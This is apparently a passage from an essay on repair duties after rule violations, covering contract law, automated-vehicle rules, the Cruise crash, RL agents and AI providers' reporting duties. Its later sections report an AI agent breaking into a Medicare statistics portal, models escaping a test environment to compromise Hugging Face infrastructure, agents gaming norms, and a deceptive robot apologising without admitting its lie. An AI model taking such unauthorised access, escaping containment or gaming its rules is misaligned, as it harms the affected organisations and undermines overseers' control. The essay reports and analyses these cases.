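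Governatori also shows how the problem can arise outside temporal logic. In some logics, an act is permitted if it happens in at least one legal situation. If a situation with a compensated violation counts as legal, the violation becomes permitted. He conjectures that all such logics have a version of the paradox.

### A duty or a price

If a contract classes late payment with interest as compliance, the buyer may see the deadline as optional. She can pay £10,000 by 8 March or buy two more weeks of credit for £500. Governatori and Rotolo encourage this reading when they suggest that a norm can mean "do x or you will be sanctioned" to the person subject to it, and that even the second option can be acceptable. Before the buyer has done anything, their definition of what ought to happen also accepts both paying on time and paying late with interest, though they concede that selecting the better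 one takes a further step.

The chain doesn't permit her to pay late, though. Governatori and Rotolo sketch rules for permission under which OA ⊗ OB makes A permitted, and makes B permitted once someone has violated the duty to do A. Neither rule permits the violation. Classifying the outcome as "sub-ideal" also records the violation. The distinction is lost only if a program reports both ideal and sub-ideal results as "compliant".

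Some economists and lawyers think the law should treat damages as the price of not performing many contractual duties. According to the theory of efficient breach, a party should break a contract if it would gain more than the other party would lose, provided it fully compensates the other party. Suppose a seller has agreed to sell a machine for £10,000 to a buyer who values it at £12,000, and someone else then offers £15,000. If the seller accepts the new offer and pays the first buyer £2,000 in damages, the first buyer is as well off as if she had received the machine, and the seller is £3,000 better off. On this theory, the chain "deliver, or else pay £2,000" wrongly ranks delivery above payment.

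One reply is that the machine could reach the same person without a breach, because the first buyer could take delivery and resell it for £15,000. The breach mainly determines who receives the extra money. The theory also assumes that damages cover the whole loss, which is doubtful if the buyer has to stop production for a month and can't prove what this cost her. But parties can agree to a real choice, such as one that lets a customer either take a minimum quantity of gas or pay for it anyway. An ordinary "or" represents such a contract better than a chain does.

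People may also treat a penalty as a price when it was meant to enforce a duty. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) reports a field experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four in the afternoon, and for the first four weeks there was no fine for being late. In the fifth week, six centres began fining parents 10 shekels per child if they were at least ten minutes late, a small amount compared with the monthly fee of about 1,400 shekels. The other four centres changed nothing.

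Late collections at the six centres roughly doubled over the next few weeks. The centres abolished the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, but lateness stayed at the higher level until the study ended in the twentieth. There was no such increase at the other four centres.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. The parents may have come to see the teachers' extra time as something they could buy, or they may have learned from the small fine that nothing worse would happen if they were late. The experiment doesn't show that large fines have the same effect. The fine was introduced as a penalty for lateness, and being on time was still supposed to come first. Putting a duty first in a chain therefore doesn't ensure that people will treat it as a duty.

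One way to tell a duty from a price is to check whether a violation still has consequences after it has been repaired. The sample internet contract charges 5% interest on late payments, but it also lets the supplier terminate after three late payments, even if the customer paid the interest each time. If interest were just the price of paying late, the supplier would have no reason to count late payments. A program that applies this clause must therefore keep a record of violations even after the customer has repaired them.

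## What an automated vehicle must do after a rule is broken

An automated car may have to respond to a broken traffic rule in under a second, whereas a contract may allow days for a repair. While the car itself is breaking a rule, it should keep the violation short and mild. Afterwards, it may have to stop, and its operator may have to report what happened. The car also has to respond to violations by others, such as a driver who cuts in too closely.

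### Limiting a violation while it lasts

When a stopped truck blocks a lane beside a solid line, a car that never crosses solid lines has to wait until the truck leaves. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) uses this example and adds that a police officer at the scene might well order the driver to cross.

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) handle such cases with a *rulebook*, a set of rules ordered by priority. They developed it for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule assigns a number to a trajectory, a whole course of events, including the movements of other road users. Zero means full compliance, and higher numbers mean worse violations. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better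 on some rule of higher priority.

Suppose the road beyond the truck is clear and the rules are, from most to least important: do not collide, do not stay stuck behind an obstacle, do not drive over the solid line, and do not take long. With invented figures, the options are:

| Trajectory | Impact speed | Stuck? | Time over the line | Time to the next junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake too late and hit the truck | 20 km/h | yes | 0 s | not reached |
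| Stop behind the truck | 0 | yes | 0 s | 600 s |
| Cross, and return once past the truck | 0 | no | 6 s | 48 s |
| Cross, and return only at the junction | 0 | no | 14 s | 45 s |

The first rule eliminates the collision and the second eliminates waiting. The third then ranks the early return above the late one, even though the late one is three seconds quicker. If the rule about the line ranked above the rule about getting stuck, the car would wait behind the truck.

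The result also depends on how the third rule measures a violation. If it recorded only whether the car crossed the line, the last two trajectories would tie on that rule, and the car would stay on the wrong side to save three seconds. Standard deontic logic has the same weakness when it puts all non-ideal worlds in one class. Censi and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how long and by how much a car exceeds a speed limit. For an unavoidable collision with a person, they measure the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that the car still slows as much as it can.

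A rulebook can leave some priorities open. If neither lane-keeping nor keeping clear of obstacles has priority, the planner may have no way to compare squeezing past the truck within the lane with crossing the line to give it more room. Developers then add priorities until the planner has a complete order.

In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) start from a complete order of the rules and combine a trajectory's violations into a single number. They round each violation to a whole number and give the more important rules the more significant digits. In decimal digits, the last two rows of the table would become 0 0 06 48 and 0 0 14 45, and an ordinary optimiser only has to find the smaller number. In their example, a car passes a broken-down vehicle, and "eventually return to the lane" is a separate rule. The planner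 rejects the collision-free trajectory that makes the most progress because it never returns to the lane.

*Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car overtaking a long truck while approaching a no-overtaking sign. If the car plans only a few seconds ahead, it complies at every step until it no longer has room to finish overtaking or pull back behind the truck. By the time the planner detects the violation, the car can only limit it.

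In a rulebook, crossing the line is still a violation, even when it is the best option. Regulations can instead treat it as an exception. Under UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) Regulation No. 157, an automated lane-keeping system may partly enter the next lane to get round an obstacle if it can't make an ordinary lane change and the manoeuvre adds no risk. It must then aim to return fully to its own lane. This duty is a condition of the permission rather than a repair for a violation, since the car has broken no rule.

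Priorities can also change with the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which making progress may matter more than staying on the correct side of the road.

### Why a ranking of outcomes forgets the past

Rulebooks apply the ranking semantics to trajectories instead of worlds, and they produce some contrary-to-duty behaviour without a special rule. Suppose the car has already spent four seconds over the line. Those four seconds are part of every remaining trajectory, so they don't affect the comparison, and returning promptly is still best.

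This works only while the violation continues. Suppose two identical cars have the same position, speed and surroundings, but one has just scraped a parked car. If the planner scores only what happens from now on, both cars have the same options with the same scores, so both drive on. The duty to stop depends on the earlier collision, which the scores leave out.

Designers can write rules that take into account whether a collision has happened. Censi and colleagues' rules apply to whole courses of events, so one could measure how many seconds a car keeps moving after a collision. Halder and colleagues' logic includes the operators "once" and "since", which can express "if there has been a collision, the car is stationary". But as defined there, these operators cover only the time since the start of the planned trajectory. A planner that starts a new trajectory after the collision therefore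 needs a record of the collision as an input.

The 25-rule evaluator in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) checks each rule against the state of the scene at one time step, so a past violation can trigger a duty only if that state includes it.

### Returning to compliance and answering for the breach

Some engineers use "repair" to mean correcting a plan before any violation occurs. Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, start with a planned trajectory that would break a traffic rule. To determine whether and how the plan can be fixed, they combine a solver, which looks for a way to satisfy the rules, with a calculation of the positions the car can still reach. This takes less computing time than planning again from scratch.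 They tested the method in detailed simulators and in the real world, and report that it repairs plans reliably enough for real-time use. If the car adopts the corrected plan early enough, it never breaks the rule and has no violation to make up for.

Other researchers encode the traffic rules themselves. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) reports that Bhuiyan modelled the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, in defeasible deontic logic and evaluated the model on simulated overtaking scenarios. The logic can express reparation chains, but the simulations test a repair norm only if some scenarios begin after a breach, for instance with a car still beside a truck when the solid line starts.

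*Mind the Gaps* (2025) simulates vehicles that follow rules from the British Highway Code but can break them in certain situations. The program then detects the violation, considers any mitigating circumstances and decides whether a penalty applies. The penalty for ignoring a traffic sign, for example, is a £100 fine and three penalty points. The paper uses "reparation" and "penalty" interchangeably, although a fine like this does not repair any harm the violation caused.

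After a crash, the law requires more than a return to normal driving. California requires drivers to stop at the scene, but a robotaxi has no human driver. The UNECE regulation places a similar duty on the lane-keeping system itself, which must respond to a collision in line with national traffic rules, for example by stopping. This duty covers any collision that a "competent and careful human driver" could be expected to recognise, so it sets a standard for noticing collisions as well as responding to them.

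California also changed how the police deal with driverless cars. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles announced the new rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Since 1 July, officers have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of AV noncompliance" for a moving violation (The Washington Times, 2026). The manufacturer must forward the notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there was a crash (Tarantas News, *California's New Autonomous Vehicle Rules Close Regulatory Loophole*, 2026). A manufacturer that misses the deadline may lose its permit.

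The department investigates each notice and decides what the manufacturer must correct. The car breaks the rule but the company has to respond, so a formal version of the norm must specify who owes each obligation. The remedy may also be a software change to every car in the fleet, which may prevent further violations but does nothing about the original one.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) has sought a three-year renewal of its separate federal requirement to report crashes involving automated vehicles, with fewer reporting burdens.

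### Responding to someone else's violation

The UNECE regulation sets minimum following distances, but another driver can make a car fall short of them. At 60 km/h the minimum is 26.7 metres. If a driver cuts in and leaves only 15 metres, the automated car must restore the distance at the next opportunity, without braking harshly unless there is an emergency. If it slows to 55 km/h, the minimum falls to about 23.7 metres, and the gap reaches that length in a little over six seconds. The limit on braking protects the drivers behind, who would otherwise have to brake hard too.

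For more dangerous cut-ins, the regulation specifies when the car must be able to avoid a collision. If the other vehicle is 6 metres per second slower and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the car must avoid a collision whenever more than 0.85 seconds remain before impact. With less time, a collision may be unavoidable, but the system must still try to minimise the risk and may not switch itself off.

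Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed a more general approach in 2017, called *responsibility-sensitive safety*. It defines a safe distance and a "proper response" for a car that no longer has one. For a car following another in the same lane, the safe distance is:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2c

Here v is the speed of the rear car and w that of the front car. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, accelerates at no more than a during that time, and then brakes at b or more. The front car can brake at no more than c. If both travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5, a = 2, b = 4 and c = 8, the safe distance is about 40 metres. When the front car slows and the gap falls below this distance, the rear car may accelerate at no more than 2 metres per second squared for half a second. It must then brake at 4 metres per second squared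 or more until the gap is safe again.

The proper response is a repair norm with a precise trigger, a time limit and an end point. The car doesn't have to work out who was at fault before it responds. If there is a collision, a car that failed to make the proper response is responsible for it.

Censi and colleagues claim that a rulebook fully captures responsibility-sensitive safety if it ranks collisions that are the car's fault as worse than those that others cause. In their example, a car that can't stop hits an obstacle in its own lane rather than swerve into an oncoming vehicle. When they gave the two kinds of collision equal priority in a simulation, the planner chose a different trajectory. The ranking captures how blame is allocated, but the two collision rules don't specify when to start braking, how hard, or when to stop, so the proper response would need its own rule.

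A car may also have to respond when its own driver fails to act. Under the UNECE regulation, a system that can't continue asks the driver to take over. The steps are:

1. The system issues the request and keeps driving.
2. Within four seconds, it makes the request more insistent.
3. If the driver still hasn't responded, it begins a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*, no earlier than ten seconds after the request. A severe failure allows it to begin immediately.
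4. It switches on the hazard lights and brings the car to a standstill in the place that reduces the risk most, normally slowing by no more than 4 metres per second squared.
5. The car may not move off again without manual input.

At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car covers about 360 metres in the ten seconds and another 160 while braking. The obligation to perform the manoeuvre is contrary to duty because it applies when the driver has not fulfilled the duty to take over. The condition is that the driver fails to respond, whatever the reason, so it covers both someone who ignores the request and someone who has fainted.

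On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that the new rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on a manufacturer's documented safety argument and on monitoring cars in use. They include a new regulation, No. 185, which uses the term "mitigated risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it can't continue. "Mitigated" is a weaker term than "minimal", which is sensible because stopping can also be dangerous.

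### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian and then dragged her along the road. The law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent investigated for the company. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines their reports into one timeline:

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
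|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human driver in the next lane hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph. |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead. Braking now would avoid her. |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph but classifies the collision as a side impact. |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car stops. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath. |
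| 5.8 | Wheel slip puts it into a degraded mode, and it slows down. |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. |

The pedestrian had already broken a rule by crossing against the signal, and the other driver had broken one by fleeing. Koopman argues that the Cruise car may have broken one too, because it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, and California requires drivers to take care and slow down near a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

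Pulling over was meant to make the scene safer, and it might have done so after a minor side impact. With a person under the car, the right response was to stay still. The two norms are consistent, and any of the logics discussed so far could represent them as conditional obligations with different conditions. The car followed the wrong one because it had misclassified the facts. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent identified three errors, about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car was.

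Better sensors would reduce such errors, but a repair norm should also limit the damage when they occur. Suppose blocking a lane does 1 unit of harm and dragging someone does 10,000. Pulling over without checking is then worthwhile only if the chance that someone is under the car is below 1 in 10,000. There is no basis for assuming the chance is that low when the car has just hit a person and lost track of her. Koopman concludes that the car should at least have needed approval from Cruise's remote staff before moving. It waited only a twentieth of a second, and was already pulling over when the staff connected, within five seconds of the impact.

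European law only partly addresses this problem. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), as first adopted, requires a fully automated vehicle involved in an accident to aim to stop and perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre. The vehicle may not resume normal operation until its own checks or a human operator has confirmed that it is in a safe state.

The Cruise car pulled over to reach a minimal-risk condition. The car needs confirmation before it moves only if its first stop already counts as such a condition. Otherwise, it can treat pulling over as part of the required manoeuvre. Even when confirmation is needed, it can come from the car's own checks, which may repeat the original mistake. A safer rule would forbid all movement after a collision with a person until someone has established where that person is, with an exception for an immediate danger such as fire.

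Cruise also had a duty to disclose what had happened. The next day it played, or tried to play, a video of the dragging in meetings with regulators. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* quotes Quinn Emanuel's finding that the company didn't point out the dragging verbally, even though connection problems made it hard or impossible for some regulators to see the video. The law firm also found that the evidence didn't establish an intention to mislead. Smith (2024) notes that Cruise mentioned the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA. The California DMV had already suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, partly because of the failure to disclose. In November 2024 Cruise admitted in a federal criminal case that it had submitted a false report to NHTSA and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

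A disclosure norm therefore has to specify what to report as well as when. The standards organisation SAE raised a similar issue about the new UN regulation in April 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that the draft required a report when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not when it reaches one after a conflict on the way or stops in an unsafe place. The Cruise car did eventually stop, so under that provision alone its manufacturer would not have had to report the 20 feet it travelled before stopping.

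## Repair duties for robots and software agents

Engineers can write down in advance what a car must do after a collision. Many robots and software agents instead learn what to do from rewards and penalties. If designers penalise only the violation, these agents don't learn what to do afterwards.

### A rule that is already broken

Suppose a delivery robot works on a grid with two rows of five cells. It starts at one end of the bottom row, earns 20 points for reaching the other end and loses 1 point per move. A vase stands in the middle of the bottom row, and the robot ought not to break it. The straight route takes four moves and breaks the vase, while the detour through the top row takes six. The robot loses 3 points if it sweeps up the pieces.

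A designer could make the rule a hard constraint that excludes every route on which the vase breaks. The robot then takes the detour. But if somebody pushes the robot into the vase and the vase breaks, the constraint excludes everything the robot could do next. The planner either finds no plan or drops the constraint, and either way the rule gives the robot no reason to sweep up.

A flat penalty of 10 points for breaking the vase has the same weakness. The table gives the robot's total for each option, counting moves after an accident from the middle cell:

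| Option | No penalty | 10 points for breaking the vase | The same, plus 5 for leaving the pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start: detour | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| From the start: straight on | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| From the start: straight on, sweeping up | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| After an accident: drive on | 18 | 8 | 3 |
| After an accident: sweep up, then drive on | 15 | 5 | 5 |

The flat penalty makes the detour the best option at the start. After an accident, the penalty lowers the totals for driving on and sweeping up by 10 each, so driving on still scores 3 points higher, as it would even if the penalty were 1,000. The repair norm "if the vase is broken, sweep up" adds a penalty that depends on what the robot does next, which makes sweeping up the better option.

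### Training agents on contrary-to-duty norms

In 2021 Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues gave a trained agent a *normative supervisor*, a program that uses defeasible deontic logic to work out which norms are in force. In later work the supervisor chooses the lesser evil when no action complies. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), Neufeld used this kind of reasoning during training to penalise actions that break a norm. Neufeld warned that the method might fail on contrary-to-duty norms and suggested grading the penalties by how much of the normative system an action violates. If the penalties aren't graded, an agent that has broken its primary duty may gain nothing by meeting the secondary one.

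A different method starts from the *restraining bolt*, which gives an agent extra reward whenever its behaviour satisfies a formula of temporal logic. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, show why rewarding compliance can backfire. In their example, a merchant gets 50 points for collecting wood or ore and 100 for each item delivered to market, but ought not to take wood. The bolt rewards the merchant at every step without a violation, even when there is no tree nearby, so a merchant who dawdles in a dangerous area keeps gaining points. With future points discounted by 10% per step, obeying the rule is worth more than taking wood only if the bolt's reward is above 103 points, but worth more than dawdling only if it is below 60. No reward meets both conditions, so Neufeld et al. penalise violations instead.

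Each norm can then have its own penalty. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) tested two norms in a larger version of the merchant's world. The merchant ought not to enter dangerous areas, and if bandits attack it in one, it ought to hand over its goods. The algorithm computed penalties of 2.9 for the first norm and 67.7 for the second. These are the lowest penalties that secure compliance, so they reflect how tempting each violation is, not how serious. When the experimenters forced the merchant towards the market, it passed through one dangerous area, gave up its goods there and avoided the next. For another pair of norms, finding the penalties took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

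Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, replaced that calculation with a search. They trained neural networks to play Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze and can sometimes eat the ghosts too. Three norms applied:

- Pac-Man ought not to eat ghosts.
- Pac-Man ought to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points. This norm conflicts with the first and has priority.
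- If Pac-Man eats a ghost, it ought to stop for one turn.

The best possible record is therefore one ghost and one pause. The results below are averages per game for two standard learning algorithms, DQN and PPO, each over 20 trained agents that played 10,000 games apiece:

| Training | Games with no ghost eaten in time | Ghosts eaten | Missed pauses | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no norms | 65% | 3.71 | 3.43 | 84% |
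| DQN, first two norms | 41% | 0.09 | not reported | 18% |
| DQN, all three norms | 12% | 0.86 | 0 | 77% |
| PPO, no norms | 73% | 3.64 | 3.39 | 85% |
| PPO, first two norms | 4% | 1.03 | not reported | 82% |
| PPO, all three norms | 3% | 1.10 | 0.003 | 90% |

The PPO agents missed about one pause for every 340 ghosts they ate. DQN did much better with the third norm than without it, but the search for penalties ran separately for each set of norms, so the pause may not have caused the improvement.

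The agent succeeds partly because it has a memory of whether each norm's condition has occurred. A small automaton for each norm tracks this, and the agent receives the automaton's state as an input. But the automaton needs correct information about events, which the experiment supplies and the Cruise car lacked. Training from screen images failed for every set of norms that contained the conflict, including the one with the pause. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this failure to the delay between failing to eat a ghost and receiving the penalty. Many real repair norms involve longer delays. The pause is also an easy test because it takes one turn, comes immediately and does not help the ghost.

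Developers can train an agent to follow repair duties, or check whether a finished agent follows them. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) takes the second approach. Its motivating example is a robot that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it isn't full, ought to place an order. The method checks whether the secondary obligation holds in the states that follow a violation. In the experiment, the agent was first forced to move the wrong way, because testers would otherwise have few chances to see how an agent that almost never breaks its primary duty behaves after breaking it.

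### Language models and written rules

Agents built on language models can read a rule in plain English but may apply it wrongly. *DeonticBench* (2026) contains 6,232 tasks that require a model to apply statutes and policies to a case. All eleven models tested performed poorly on its hard subsets, and more reasoning effort did not consistently improve results.

A model has to recognise a violation before it can follow a repair norm. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this skill with the Wason selection task, in which the subject picks the cards that could reveal a broken rule. For the rule "if it is sunny, then the guard is obliged to unlock the door", the right cards are "sunny" and "guard leaving". Three of nine models chose them. The paper presents this item as an example of errors, so the result is weak evidence of average performance.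 The models tested are also far behind the best ones of late 2026.

Neither test isolates contrary-to-duty reasoning. A test that did could give a model Chisholm's rules, add that the man has missed the last train, and ask which duty he has broken, what he ought to do now, and whether he ought to help his neighbours without telling them he is coming. The missed train matters because logicians disagree about what the man ought to do if he could still go but won't, so a test without it would have no agreed answer.

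### Robots that apologise

Experiments on robots that make mistakes mostly measure whether people still trust the robot. In an online study with 317 participants, Lee, Kiesler and colleagues (2010) described a service robot that brought the wrong drink. Apologies and compensation both reduced the damage to people's opinion of the service. People who wanted a good relationship with the provider responded best to an apology, while those who mainly wanted the service responded best to compensation.

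Esterwood and Robert (2023) had 400 people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and then apologised, explained, promised to do better or denied the error. None of these responses fully restored its trustworthiness, and denial was the least effective.

Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023) tested deception in a driving simulation with 341 people online and 20 in person. A robot assistant falsely warned of police ahead, then gave one of several responses. A plain "I'm sorry", which did not admit the lie, restored trust better than apologies that admitted it. An agent trained to regain its user's trust could therefore learn to apologize without saying what it did. Designers should judge a disclosure norm by whether the user learns the facts.

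### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks Claude to stop and address any "rogue" behaviour it discovers in itself, which roughly means acting outside human control. Claude should also report such behaviour, its own or another AI's, to the people it works for, even if they haven't asked. For ordinary mistakes, Anthropic wants Claude to take responsibility without excessive anxiety. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec asks a model to stay within the agreed scope of a task, limit side effects and tell the user about costly actions or possible breaches of instructions. Both documents are clearer about stopping and disclosing than about undoing the damage.

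Anthropic and OpenAI are also cautious about how their models respond to human misconduct. Anthropic allows Claude to object or refuse to continue, but for now wants it to basically rule out reporting people to outsiders without authorisation, because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough. OpenAI tells its models not to enforce law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. Anthropic's absolute prohibitions restrict only what Claude does. Claude must never help with a biological attack, but the prohibition does not oblige it to prevent one, so Claude can't justify breaking one prohibition to stop somebody else from breaking another.

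### The breach of the Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. The agent read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

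OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. The company first told Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message a day and a half later, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. On 28 September, OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

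The agent and its operator had different duties:

| Duty | Agent | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | make no further attempts once access is refused, and leave the portal | halt the run and check for similar ones |
| Disclose | report the access to whoever is supervising the run | tell the affected agency promptly, through a channel that someone is watching |
| Restore | leave the server alone | give the agency the evidence it needs, and help with repairs if asked |

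The agent's last duty did not require it to delete the file it had left on the server. Deleting the file would have meant using the vulnerability again, which would have been a second unauthorised act and could have destroyed evidence. The decision to delete it belonged to Services Australia.

OpenAI, the operator, did not identify the breach for up to 54 days, then knew about it for at least 29 more without telling the agency. A norm such as "if you know of a breach, report it at once" covers only the second period. Without a further duty to look for breaches, an operator could avoid having to report them by not checking. If the agent did mention the access in June, nobody acted on it, so the operator also needs a duty to read and respond to such reports.

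*OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI also set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk. *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company admitted to Australian lawmakers on 6 October that it had mishandled the incident.

### Reporting duties under the EU AI Act

*Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) identifies a contrary-to-duty obligation in Article 20 of the EU's AI Act. Providers must ensure that high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, meet the Act's requirements. If a provider has reason to think its system does not meet them, the provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Because this duty depends on what the provider believes, it can apply even when the system turns out to comply. This is sensible because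 waiting for proof would leave a dangerous system in use.

The EU has postponed the start of a group of duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 20. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for another of these duties, the assessment of effects on fundamental rights.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for a first report, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. The deadlines run from when the provider learns that its model was involved, so they don't solve late detection.

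Commentators disagree about which incidents the duty covers. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the Act required this report but may not require one for future incidents. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required even this one. The Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as death, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A break-in that does little damage may therefore not count, even if it clearly shows that a model acts without authorisation. The Medicare breach might not have counted even if it had happened in Europe.

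In November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed in response.

### When repair goes wrong

Repairing a violation can do more harm than the violation itself. An agent that has deleted one customer's record might restore yesterday's backup and erase everyone else's work since then. Stopping can also be harmful, such as halfway through a transfer between accounts. A safer norm lets the agent finish or reverse a step only if it has the authority to do so and can predict the result, and otherwise requires it to pause and ask.

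An agent may also treat repair as permission to violate a norm. Suppose sweeping up loses the delivery robot 1 point instead of 3, and its designer counts a broken vase as full compliance once the pieces are gone. Going straight through then earns 15 points and the detour 14, so the robot breaks the vase on purpose. Keeping the original 10-point penalty prevents this. Rewarding the robot for sweeping up is also risky, because a large enough reward makes it worth breaking vases. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, studies a related problem called *norm avoidance*, in which an agent games its norms, for example by bringing about the exception that frees it from one.

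An agent that acts against other people's violations runs a different risk, because it may be wrong about them. Suppose one task in 1,000 involves misconduct, and an agent recognises 99% of such cases but wrongly suspects 1% of innocent users. Only about one in eleven of its suspicions is then correct, so if it locks accounts or contacts the police each time, it harms about ten innocent people for every guilty one. If it instead declines to continue and tells the user why, an innocent user can explain or take the task elsewhere.
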